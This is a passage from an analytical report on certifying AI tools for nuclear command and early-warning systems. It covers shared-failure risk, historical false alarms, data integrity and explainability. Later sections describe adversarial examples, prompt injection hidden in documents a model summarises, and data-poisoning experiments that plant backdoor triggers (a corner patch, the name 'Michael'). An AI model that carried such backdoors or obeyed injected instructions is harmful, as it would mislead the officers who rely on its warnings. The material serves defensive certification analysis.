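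0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or once in a thousand, which is about nine hours a year. Now suppose that the paths share a piece of software that fails 1% of the time and takes all three down with it. They must then be down together at least once in a hundred, or about 88 hours a year. If that 1% is part of each path's 10%, the full figure is about 1.07%.

Adding a fourth path that uses the same software would reduce the figure only to about 1.01%. Making the software fail half as often would reduce it to about 0.6% without a new path. Because of this common-cause problem, a certifier should not count paths without checking what they share.

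The old American system's lack of uniformity may have given it some protection. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute (not the Hays cited above) describes it as a patchwork with no single operating system or programming language. His *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) quotes General John Hyten, then commander of STRATCOM, who told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months. Hyten added that he could not really explain why the system worked so well, because it had been built fifty years earlier through different kinds of pathways. Replacing those pathways with a common digital network could remove a safeguard that nobody had written down as a requirement.

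*Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, asking how many satellites an adversary would have to shoot down if the United States spread nuclear command and control across 400 of them. A constellation that large is a good defense against an attack that destroys satellites one at a time, but a much weaker one against a fault in software that all 400 run.

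### What the published requirements ask for

The US nuclear command system must work at all times, including during and after an attack on the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what this requires of the communications links. They need high availability, resistance to jamming and other electronic countermeasures, and enough redundancy to carry messages after several nodes are lost. They must also keep working through the effects of nuclear explosions.

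Engineers harden equipment against nuclear effects by building it to withstand radiation and electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. The Department of Defense's *The Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Survivability Policy* (2015) required hardening for all mission-critical equipment used in nuclear command communications. It also required programmes to assure that hardness, and to maintain and check it while the equipment was in service. The later checks matter because an unsuitable replacement part could undo the protection.

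The Pentagon reissued this instruction in June 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *DOW Updates CBRN Survivability Requirements* that the instruction covers mission-critical systems that the Pentagon expects to operate in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear conditions. Programmes on any purchasing route must include survivability in their requirements, engineering plans and test strategies. They must demonstrate compliance through testing, evaluation, assessments and modelling, and fix weaknesses throughout a system's life. Smith does not mention the older rule on hardening command equipment, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon kept it unchanged.

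The instruction lets each programme set its own numbers. The 2015 version required a system's requirements document to state threshold and objective values, which the system could then fail to meet. These values are generally not public for nuclear command systems. The instruction addresses contaminated and nuclear environments, so a radio could meet it and still be easy to jam.

A usable anti-jam threshold would have to specify both the interference and the required result. For example, it might require a message of a given length to reach a receiver within two minutes while a jammer of a given power operates at a given distance. The law requires the Pentagon to assess the resilience of NC3 to cyberattacks every year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

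### A published availability figure

At least one link has numerical thresholds for connectivity. A June 2020 STRATCOM instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems, which the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request, sets them for the radio link through which an aircraft can send launch commands to missile silos. Based on exercises from the previous twelve months, connectivity of 99% or higher is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable. If the score counts successful contacts with 150 silos, the link could miss one silo in a test and still get the top grade, but missing seven would be unacceptable.

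The instruction also covers every step from sending an order to releasing a weapon. Each military service must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and take every necessary action in time. STRATCOM uses the result to find deficiencies and trends but leaves it out of its estimates of weapon reliability. Hayes shows that this omission can hide a lower overall chance of success. If a missile has a 0.90 chance of working and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving the order and acting on it, the chance that both succeed is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765.

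Hayes worries that such measurements give commanders false confidence about war. He relies on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who argued that no single probability could meaningfully describe wartime connectivity. Connectivity would change from minute to minute as explosions disturbed the atmosphere, aircraft moved out of range, batteries ran down and generators ran out of fuel. Procedures would change too, so peacetime tests are a poor guide to wartime performance.

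Carter's argument is a good reason not to treat 99% as a forecast. The figure can still be used to reject equipment, since a link that often fails on a quiet day is unlikely to do better in a war. For wartime performance, a certifier could specify the conditions a system must work under instead of estimating how likely they are. For example, a genuine order would have to reach a stated share of the forces within ten minutes with any two named command posts and one satellite out of action. Testers could check part of this by switching off those nodes in an exercise, but they would have to rely on models for the nuclear effects.

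Other countries' requirements are much harder to find. In 2019, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues found no common standards of performance for nuclear command systems, which differ technically between states.

### Fifty missiles at F. E. Warren

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the US total. Five underground launch centres shared control of the missiles over buried cables and took turns sending queries to check each missile's condition. One centre began transmitting in the wrong time slot, and the queries blocked one another. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared this to 50 people speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

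The first press reports, relayed in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), blamed a power failure. There was no sign of sabotage, and investigators later found that a replacement circuit card in a computer was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated, according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*.

Crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. They moved control of all 50 missiles to one launch centre, and most of the other centres soon rejoined the network. Security forces inspected every launch site, which took several hours (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). If the president had ordered a launch during the outage, an airborne launch centre could have taken over.

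The same fault had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations from that incident. One was to lay a straightedge across the top of the cards after replacing any of them, to check that they were level. The investigators thought this check might have prevented the 2010 failure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* argued that the outage made no difference to national security, since the missiles carried only about 3% of the country's warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, called it a very serious reliability issue. Both views are reasonable. The United States could still have retaliated, but the squadron's five launch centres had not provided the redundancy they were designed for.

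Noonan's experience shows how misleading ordinary failure rates can be. In 300 shifts of 24 hours, he saw contact with a single missile fail three or four times. If he was watching the usual ten missiles, contact with any given missile failed about once every 850 days. If such failures were independent, the chance of losing contact with all 50 missiles on the same day would be less than 1 in 10^140.

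An annual average would also have hidden the incident, because a link that is down for 45 minutes is still available for 99.99% of the year. It would be better for examiners to make one launch centre transmit out of turn on a test network and check whether the others could still reach the missiles. This test would give a clear pass or fail result without requiring examiners to estimate how often a technician might seat a card badly.

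### When an AI tool is lost

A program that helps staff read sensor data or choose a route for messages can fail in the same ways as a communications link, and may also depend on one. If a large AI model runs in a distant data centre, jamming could cut a command aircraft off from the model when its crew most needed help. A copy on board would avoid this, but it would need power, cooling and maintenance.

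Before admitting such a tool, a certifier should know which tasks the staff would still have to perform without it. Suppose a program sorts 200 possible missile tracks an hour, and four officers working by hand can check 15 each, or 60 in total. If the officers had to take over the whole job, 140 tracks an hour would go unchecked. They would need a smaller job, perhaps checking only the tracks that both infrared and radar sensors had reported. If this cut the number to 50 an hour, they could keep up, though they might miss a real missile that only one kind of sensor had detected. These figures are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones.

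Staff must also be able to take over immediately. The crews at F. E. Warren needed about 45 minutes to isolate a fairly simple fault, which is longer than the warning time for a missile fired from another continent. A certifier should therefore not assume that engineers will restore an AI tool in time for the decision it was meant to support.

The manual fallback may have to last for days if jamming or denial of service continues through a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. If the manual work takes four officers at a time in eight-hour shifts, the command needs at least twelve trained officers, before allowing for illness or rest days. A command that had used the AI tool to reduce its staff to six could pass a one-hour test but would have only two rested officers for the second shift.

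The Pentagon already separates a "thick line" of communications for daily work and crisis management from a "thin line" that must survive an attack. AI could reasonably be allowed on the thick line first. The thin line would have to work with every AI tool switched off and still carry an order from the president to the crews.

Skills are harder to preserve than equipment. Bracken argues that drill, experience and realistic practice matter more to performance than better software or hardened systems. On 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's command centre waited fourteen minutes for a representative of the Federal Aviation Administration to join an emergency call. The telephone line worked, but the official who finally joined knew nothing about the emergency procedures and could not contact colleagues who did.

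Crews who use an AI tool every day will get less practice at the work it does. New officers could learn the manual method first, and all crews could face exercises in which the tool fails without warning. The exercises should use separate training equipment, since a training tape on a live warning computer caused the 1979 false alarm. To show with 95% confidence that crews fail no more than 5% of the time without the tool, testers would need about 60 exercises in which no crew fails. They could pool results from several crews if they chose the crews at random.

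### What a system should do when it is cut off

A weapon or command post that loses contact can stop and wait, which protects negative control, or carry on by some other means, which protects positive control. Hays calls the first approach "fail-safe" and the second "fail-deadly".

The F. E. Warren outage affected both positive control and protection against unauthorised launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that public debate had concentrated on readiness and missed the greater danger of an unauthorised launch. Launch crews normally have a short time to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt, but during the outage they could do neither. Blair accepted that the danger was remote, and the Air Force said there had never been any risk of an unauthorised launch because other safeguards were working.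 The crews had still lost one layer of protection, while the airborne backup for positive control remained.

Missiles that rejected every command after losing contact with their crews would have closed this gap, but an adversary could then have disabled the squadron by cutting its communications. Automatic security measures can create the same problem. If a link shuts down whenever it detects an intruder, an intruder could block a genuine order by triggering the shutdown.

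Equipment that carries messages should keep trying every approved route, but equipment that arms or launches a weapon should do nothing until it receives an authenticated order. No machine should treat silence as an order. Under this rule, the state loses positive control if every route fails, so it has to provide more routes or delegate some authority to people. The United States does both. According to Hays, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations if the ground centres stop working, under procedures that remain classified. Delegation risks unauthorised or mistaken use, but an officer can at least ask whether the silence has an innocent explanation.

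The choice is easier for AI tools because most of them only support decisions. A program that reroutes messages could return to a fixed list of routes when it loses contact with its operators. One that combines sensor data could withdraw its assessment and show which feeds are missing. Officers would have less information at a bad moment, but they would know to start the manual procedure.

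## False and corrupted data

When jamming cuts off a data feed, the people who rely on it can usually tell. False data is harder to notice because the equipment seems to be working. A nuclear weapons system can lose the integrity of its data and commands in four main ways:

- **Accidental corruption:** a fault or a mistake puts wrong data into the system.
- **An altered message:** somebody changes a message on its way or forges a new one.
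- **A false signal from outside:** a sensor accurately records something that looks like a missile, such as sunlight on a cloud. If an adversary creates the signal on purpose, this is spoofing.
- **A model corrupted in training:** somebody tampers with the examples an AI model learns from, so that it misreads accurate data.

### What authentication can prove

Secure communications systems usually attach an authentication tag to each message. The sender's equipment calculates the tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver's equipment checks that the tag matches the message. If an intruder changed "0 missiles" to "2 missiles", the old tag would no longer match, and the intruder could not calculate a new one without the key. A counter or time stamp in the message also lets the receiver's equipment reject a genuine order that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

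Authentication works for launch orders, because an order is genuine if the right person sent it and nobody has changed it. A missile warning can meet both conditions and still be false. If a satellite's software mistakes a sunlit cloud for a rocket, the report will carry a valid authentication tag and every receiver will accept it, because the tag shows only who sent the report and that it wasn't altered.

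American law has a similar gap. As Hays quotes it, the AI policy in the fiscal 2025 defence act covers messages from command authorities but not the warning data that sensors send to the president.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass Soviet missile attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Its computers automatically sent the warning to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which at the time controlled US bombers and land-based missiles.

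Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*, a set of White House memos, that the apparent attack was a test scenario that had entered the live warning display by accident. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the popular account that somebody loaded the wrong tape a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly.

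SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, without NORAD's processing. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the warning satellites were working normally but had reported no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles either. An emergency conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. During the alarm, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

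Lin's warning that a realistic tape would imitate every sensor applies to a computer that receives only the simulated data. In 1979 the officers had another source of data, which revealed the error.

Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told Carter that the Pentagon had eliminated the chance of a repeat by banning anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without advance coordination. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the Air Force later spent $16 million on a separate test facility. This was a stronger safeguard because the ban depended on people following it, while the facility let engineers test software without using the live computers.

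The next false alarms had a different cause. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more, according to Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) puts the new total at 200. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles. A few minutes later, the Pentagon's display showed 200. The alarm lasted about half an hour, during which an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

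NORAD checked its circuits by constantly sending the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Engineers concluded that a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages had randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, looked normal, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

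Officers recognised the error within minutes because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The last two clues were partly luck, because if the fault had sent the same plausible number to every command post, only the sensor data would have exposed it.

NORAD installed software to catch a repeat, then ran the system as it had been on 3 June to find the fault. On 6 June the false warnings returned. The new software did not stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then made more thorough changes:

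- It switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.
- It changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning.
- It added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- It added a display of outgoing messages.

SAC also told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

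Authentication might not have helped, because a tag calculated after the data passed through the bad chip would have matched the false message. A tag would have exposed the fault only if a computer had calculated it before the data reached the chip. NORAD did add a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from each message that reveals accidental changes in transit. Because the check uses no secret key, an intruder could alter a message and recalculate the number to match.

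Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the computers' errors. Their conclusion seems right about those two nights but less reassuring about others. Scott Sagan of Stanford University, whose criticism the National Security Archive recounts, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A false alarm also leads to real actions that the other side may detect, such as starting bomber engines. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond with an alert of their own, an American official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good.

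False data can also weaken the "always" half of the always/never rule. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began while they were looking for the source of stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause somebody to ignore a real warning. An adversary could therefore benefit from sending false warnings even if nobody believed them. GAO reported in 1985 that false events had continued after the repairs.

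### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from a new group of Soviet satellites. The warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) identifies sunlight as the probable cause. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, close to the edge of the Earth. At that angle, a rising missile would stand out against black space, and the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. That night the sun, a satellite and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were almost exactly in line. High clouds over the base could then have reflected bright sunlight to the satellite through relatively little air.

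Petrov judged the alarm false, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes. His judgement was good, but the number of missiles would be a poor general test of whether an alarm is real. The American displays in 1979 and 1980 showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, so those false alarms would have seemed real by that test, and a real attack might begin with only a few.

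The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably overstated. His bunker reported to a higher command centre, and *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) finds that early warning had a fairly limited role in Soviet nuclear operations.

The following year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields from another angle. The sun could not line up with both satellites at once, so at least one would always have a view without reflections. Engineers later added filters to the hardware and software. The usual data protections would not have prevented this alarm, because the sensor recorded real infrared light and nobody had altered the report.

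### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

A second infrared satellite protects against false alarms from reflected sunlight, but the same software error could affect both satellites. The American rule of checking infrared warnings against radar gives more protection. A sunlit cloud can imitate the heat of a rocket engine, but it does not produce a radar track that moves like a missile. Hart and Goldwater call the rule a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the warning system. Podvig describes a similar Soviet plan from 1972 to back up the satellites with radars.

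Radars can also produce false warnings. On 3 October 1979, an American radar picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false report of a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon called William Odom, a White House military aide, at 4 a.m. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

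In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket whose speed and altitude resembled those of an American Trident missile. Forden and colleagues think that Russia's satellites reassured its leaders by showing no launches from the missile fields in the United States. But the satellites could not reliably detect Tridents launched from submarines in the Atlantic or Pacific. A second sensor can confirm or contradict the first only if it covers the same area.

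Requiring both satellites and radars to detect an attack can delay or prevent confirmation of a real one. Radars detect a missile later than satellites do, which matters most when a submarine fires from nearby. If each kind of sensor independently detects 99% of attacks, both will detect the same attack only about 98% of the time. An adversary could also prevent confirmation by disabling the radars. The display should therefore distinguish between a working radar that detects nothing and a radar that has stopped working.

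An AI model that combines infrared and radar data could unintentionally remove the protection of requiring both to indicate an attack. Suppose a model gives each object an infrared score and a radar score between 0 and 1. It adds 80% of the infrared score to 20% of the radar score and reports an attack if the total is above 0.7. A cloud that scores 1 on infrared and 0 on radar gets a total of 0.8, so the model reports an attack that the radar data does not support. Training could produce weights like these if infrared was more reliable than radar in most of the training examples.

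A fault in the combined model could also make both feeds appear to agree. It would be safer to give each sensor its own program, developed by separate teams from separate data, and to combine the two results with a simple fixed rule. A model that receives both feeds could still be used for advice, but its output should not count as confirmation. Officers would also need to see each sensor's data directly, because doing so exposed the American false alarms.

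### How often an alarm would be genuine

Even a very accurate warning program will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The figures here are invented. Suppose that satellites detect 1,000 harmless heat events a year, such as fires and reflections, and that the program mistakes one in 1,000 of them for an attack:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm a year

Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 0.001 a year and that the program detects 99% of attacks:

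0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 genuine alarms a year

The chance that any given alarm is genuine is then

0.00099 ÷ (1 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. An official who knew only that the program was right about 99.9% of harmless events and 99% of attacks might assume that an alarm was almost certainly real.

According to Hart and Goldwater, American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Only a few of those 78 led to the next level of alert, and none of the events was an attack.

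A second sensor makes an alarm much more believable if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose radar also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 false infrared alarms. The table compares this with a case in which 5% of false alarms come from a common-cause failure that affects both sensors.

| Invented case | False alarms per year | Genuine alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
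|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared only | 1 | 0.00099 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Infrared and independent radar | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 1 in 2 |
| Infrared and radar with a shared fault | 0.051 | 0.00098 | 1 in 53 |

The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that week at 1%. The infrared program would then produce about 0.0099 genuine alarms and 0.019 false ones in the week, so about one alarm in three would be genuine, even though the program would be no more accurate than before. If the leaders had overestimated the chance of an attack, they would also trust the alarm too much, and testing the software could not correct that error.

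### Inputs designed to mislead a model

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that adversaries could distort early-warning analysis with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The changes may be too small for a person to notice.

A very simple model shows why small changes can matter. It multiplies each of the 10,000 pixels in an image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a missile if the total is high enough. Suppose an adversary changes every pixel by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the total. The total rises by

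10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.01. Testing the model with random noise would therefore make it look about a hundred times steadier than it would be against an adversary.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated range can alter the model's answer. In the simple model, if an image scores 0.5 above the cut-off, changing every pixel by 0.005 could lower the score by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5, so changes of less than 0.005 per pixel cannot reverse the answer. The guarantee covers every pattern of changes in that range, including patterns that no tester has thought of. For a large neural network, the calculation is much harder, and the range that engineers can guarantee is usually narrower than the range the model would withstand.

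A more basic limit is that the guarantee shows only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong. The reflections in 1983 were large natural signals, well outside the small changes that such certificates usually cover. An adversary who builds a decoy is not limited to small changes either. However, an adversary without access to the data link would have to change what a distant satellite sees, which is much harder than editing an image file.

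Language models have an additional weakness because they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. A document that an analyst asks a model to summarise might contain a hidden instruction to leave something out, which is called prompt injection. Authentication does not solve this, because an intercepted message may really have come from the adversary, who could have written it for the model to read. A certifier could require that a model which reads outside text cannot send data into the warning system. An officer could still receive a misleading summary, so the original document should be available too.

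### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. This can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input. A warning model with a backdoor could pass every test that did not include the trigger.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a large amount of good data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. In one experiment, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits. The training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then tested whether the patch would make the network misread 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned.

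With only this data, the network read 9.8% of the patched test digits as 7s. When Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network misread no more than 0.3% of the same digits without a patch, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost nothing wrong. The network nearly always misread patched images of 0 to 4 with or without the extra data, but the extra data made the backdoor spread to other digits.

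The effect was clearer in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer in German, then collected 5,000 lists of numbers from it and attached the name Michael to each request. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. After they added 100,000 clean lists without the name to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not make it answer in German.

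Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause of the German answers unclear, because the number task and the name always appear together. The clean lists contain the task without the name, so the model learns to connect German with the name. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that the model picks up:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, it is about 0.76. This resembles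 the measured rise from 0% to 72%, but the constants are illustrative, and Clarke and colleagues describe the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

Clean data does not always make poisoning more effective. Clarke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schrodi and colleagues in which taking a quarter of the data from a clean source nearly eliminated a similar effect. They also cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, in which about 250 poisoned documents could create a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, however much clean data the researchers added. In a training set of 100 million documents, 250 would be one in 400,000, so a rule that allowed up to 0.1% of the data to be suspect would offer no protection against such an attack.

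These experiments used small models and poisoned data the researchers made themselves, and none involved military data. They still show that a certifier cannot clear a batch of data by training a model on only that batch. The certifier would need to test the final model, and test it again whenever developers retrained it with more data, even clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal an example's source, since these could act as triggers, but they have not tested this.

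### Learning without a real attack

No recordings of a large nuclear attack exist, so developers of an AI warning model have to use substitutes. They have plenty of real data on harmless events, as well as recordings of test launches and of missiles fired in conventional wars. American satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched during the 1991 Gulf War, according to Forden and colleagues. These recordings show what one or a few missiles look like, but not hundreds launched together while an adversary jams the radars.

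Developers would have to simulate large attacks, and the model could learn to recognize simulated images rather than attacks. Suppose all the attacks in its training data are simulated, all the harmless events are real, and the simulated images are slightly smoother than the real ones. The model could get a perfect score by classifying smooth images as attacks and rough ones as harmless. It would then classify a real attack as harmless, because the images would be rough. Testing it on more images from the same simulator would not reveal the mistake.

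Developers could reduce this risk by simulating harmless events as well, so that the simulator's quirks appear in both groups. They could also keep some recordings of real launches out of the training data and use them only for the final test. However, states know that others watch their test launches, and a missile used in a war might look different from those recordings because it was disguised or was a new type.

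### Thresholds for trustworthy data

The table shows how three possible thresholds for integrity would have dealt with the historical alarms and with a poisoned model.

| Candidate threshold | Test data, 1979 | Faulty chip, 1980 | Sunlight, 1983 | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated record of where data came from | Could have stopped it | Only if the record was made before the fault | No effect | Helps to trace the poison |
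| Certified robustness within a stated range | No effect | No effect | Probably no effect | No effect if the trigger falls outside the range |
| Confirmation from an independent sensor | Exposed the error | Exposed the error | Supported Petrov's judgement | Limits the harm if the model handles only one sensor |

A record of origin is the easiest safeguard to check. Each reading would carry an authenticated record of which sensor produced it, when, and which programs had processed it since. A live display would reject anything without a valid record, including test data. Developers could keep the same kind of record for training data, and a certifier could refuse any model trained on examples of unknown origin. The record cannot show that an example is harmless, but it would help investigators find every model trained on data from a bad source.

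Independent confirmation gives the broadest protection, and testers can check it without estimating any probabilities. They would feed a false attack into one sensor channel at a time on a separate copy of the system, which would fail the test if it ever reported a confirmed attack. They could then repeat the test on each program that handles the data, including any AI model. Certified robustness would be a useful extra requirement for a model that reads images, provided the certificate stated the range of image changes it covered.

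A certifier could also set a maximum rate of false alarms, but only together with a maximum rate of missed attacks, because a program that never raised an alarm would meet the first limit. Soviet satellites reduced false alarms by viewing missile fields at a shallow angle through selected infrared wavelengths, but according to Forden and colleagues, this meant they missed the first minute or so of a missile's flight.

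The false-alarm limit is much easier to test. By the 3/p rule, confirming a limit of one mistake in 1,000 harmless events would take 3,000 such events without a mistake. That would take three years at 1,000 events a year, or much less with stored recordings. The events would have to cover every season, because 3,000 recorded in June would not have revealed a reflection that depended on the sun's position in late September. Confirming a limit of 1% on missed attacks would take only about 300 realistic attacks without a miss, but testers would have to simulate nearly all of them.

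Until better evidence exists, a certifier could avoid relying on the model for either limit. The model would be allowed to rank and describe possible launches, but not to delete any that the older software had detected or to confirm an attack. Its errors would be less likely to hide a real missile or turn a false warning into a confirmed one. The model would also be less useful, because officers would still have to check every false track the older software produced.

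## Explainability

An officer who has to judge a missile warning will want to know where it came from and why the software raised it. Officials and researchers often ask for "explainable" AI in nuclear systems, but they use the word for four different things:

- a record of how developers built the system and what it did, including its training data, its versions and the sensor readings behind each alert
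- a model simple enough to inspect, such as a list of five fixed rules that a person can follow from input to output
- an explanation that a second program produces afterwards for an opaque model, often by colouring the parts of an image that seem to have mattered most
- the written reasoning in which a language model works through a problem before it answers

| | Designer | Certifier | Warning officer | Head of state |
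|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Can trace a fault to a change in data or code | Can confirm that the installed version is the tested one | Can see which sensors an alert came from | Can learn whether AI shaped the advice |
| Inspectable model | Can predict what a change will do | Can check every rule, even for untested inputs | Can rework the result by hand | Can ask which rule raised the alarm |
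| Explanation produced afterwards | Can notice reliance on irrelevant features | Gets clues but no proof | Gets a hint about where to look | Gets very little |
| Written reasoning | Can find mistakes and cheating in training | Gets clues but no proof | Can compare stated facts with the data | Gets a readable account that may be false |

An inspectable model is sometimes less accurate, because a model with five rules may miss patterns that a neural network would find. Explaining a neural network's output afterwards avoids this loss of accuracy, but the explanation is only an estimate. One common method covers part of an image and measures how far the model's score falls. Suppose a warning model gives a score of 1 if it finds either a rocket plume or a scratch on the lens, and an image contains both. Covering either one leaves the score at 1 because the other is still visible. The method would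 therefore rate both as unimportant, although together they account for the entire score.

### Questioning a warning in a few minutes

The argument for a minimum standard is that nobody can responsibly act on a warning without being able to question it. It has four premises:

1. An officer who passes on a warning is responsible for judging whether it is sound.
2. A model's average accuracy does not show whether this particular warning is right, so the officer has to question it.
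3. The officer has time to do that.
4. Questioning a warning means finding out why the model gave it.

If all four were true, no opaque model should produce warnings.

The officer is responsible only if they have the authority to disbelieve the system, as the American officers did in 1979 and 1980. If a procedure required officers to pass on every alert that the software rated above 90%, whoever wrote the procedure would bear most of the responsibility. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) likewise warns that an organisation's procedures can instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

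In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) rightly point out that even a highly accurate launch detector may produce an occasional false alarm. They argue that the possible consequences oblige people to check every detection.

Checking an AI system's answer may use up whatever time the system saves, although supporters of AI expect it to give leaders longer to decide. Suppose that software cuts the time to identify a launch from four minutes to one. If officers then need four minutes to understand and check the result, they have lost a minute overall. Checking takes longer when the model is opaque, because the officers have to work out its reasons as well as look at the data.

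The last premise is the weakest. The officers who rejected the 1979 alarm did not know why NORAD's computers were showing an attack, and Petrov did not know that sunlight on clouds had caused the alarm he rejected. These officers needed independent evidence of whether an attack was under way, and an explanation of the computers' output might only have taken up their time.

So the argument supports a right to see the evidence more strongly than a right to see the model's reasons. The two rights are harder to separate when the model's output is a judgement rather than a detection. An officer can't check a language model's assessment that an adversary is preparing to strike against any single radar. The officer would need the passages and images behind the assessment, which a good record can supply, and some explanation of how they support it.

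In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that leaders in a crisis may be too rushed to ask what part AI played in their intelligence reports. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Officials can meet this modest demand by keeping a record of AI use, but disclosure does not tell a leader whether the AI was right.

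Opacity could also weaken the "always" half of the always/never rule. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) cites Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in AI governance, who argues that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled facilities such as nuclear control systems contributes to doubts about their decisions in an emergency. Officers who doubted a true warning might run out of time to act on it.

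### Whether good performance is enough

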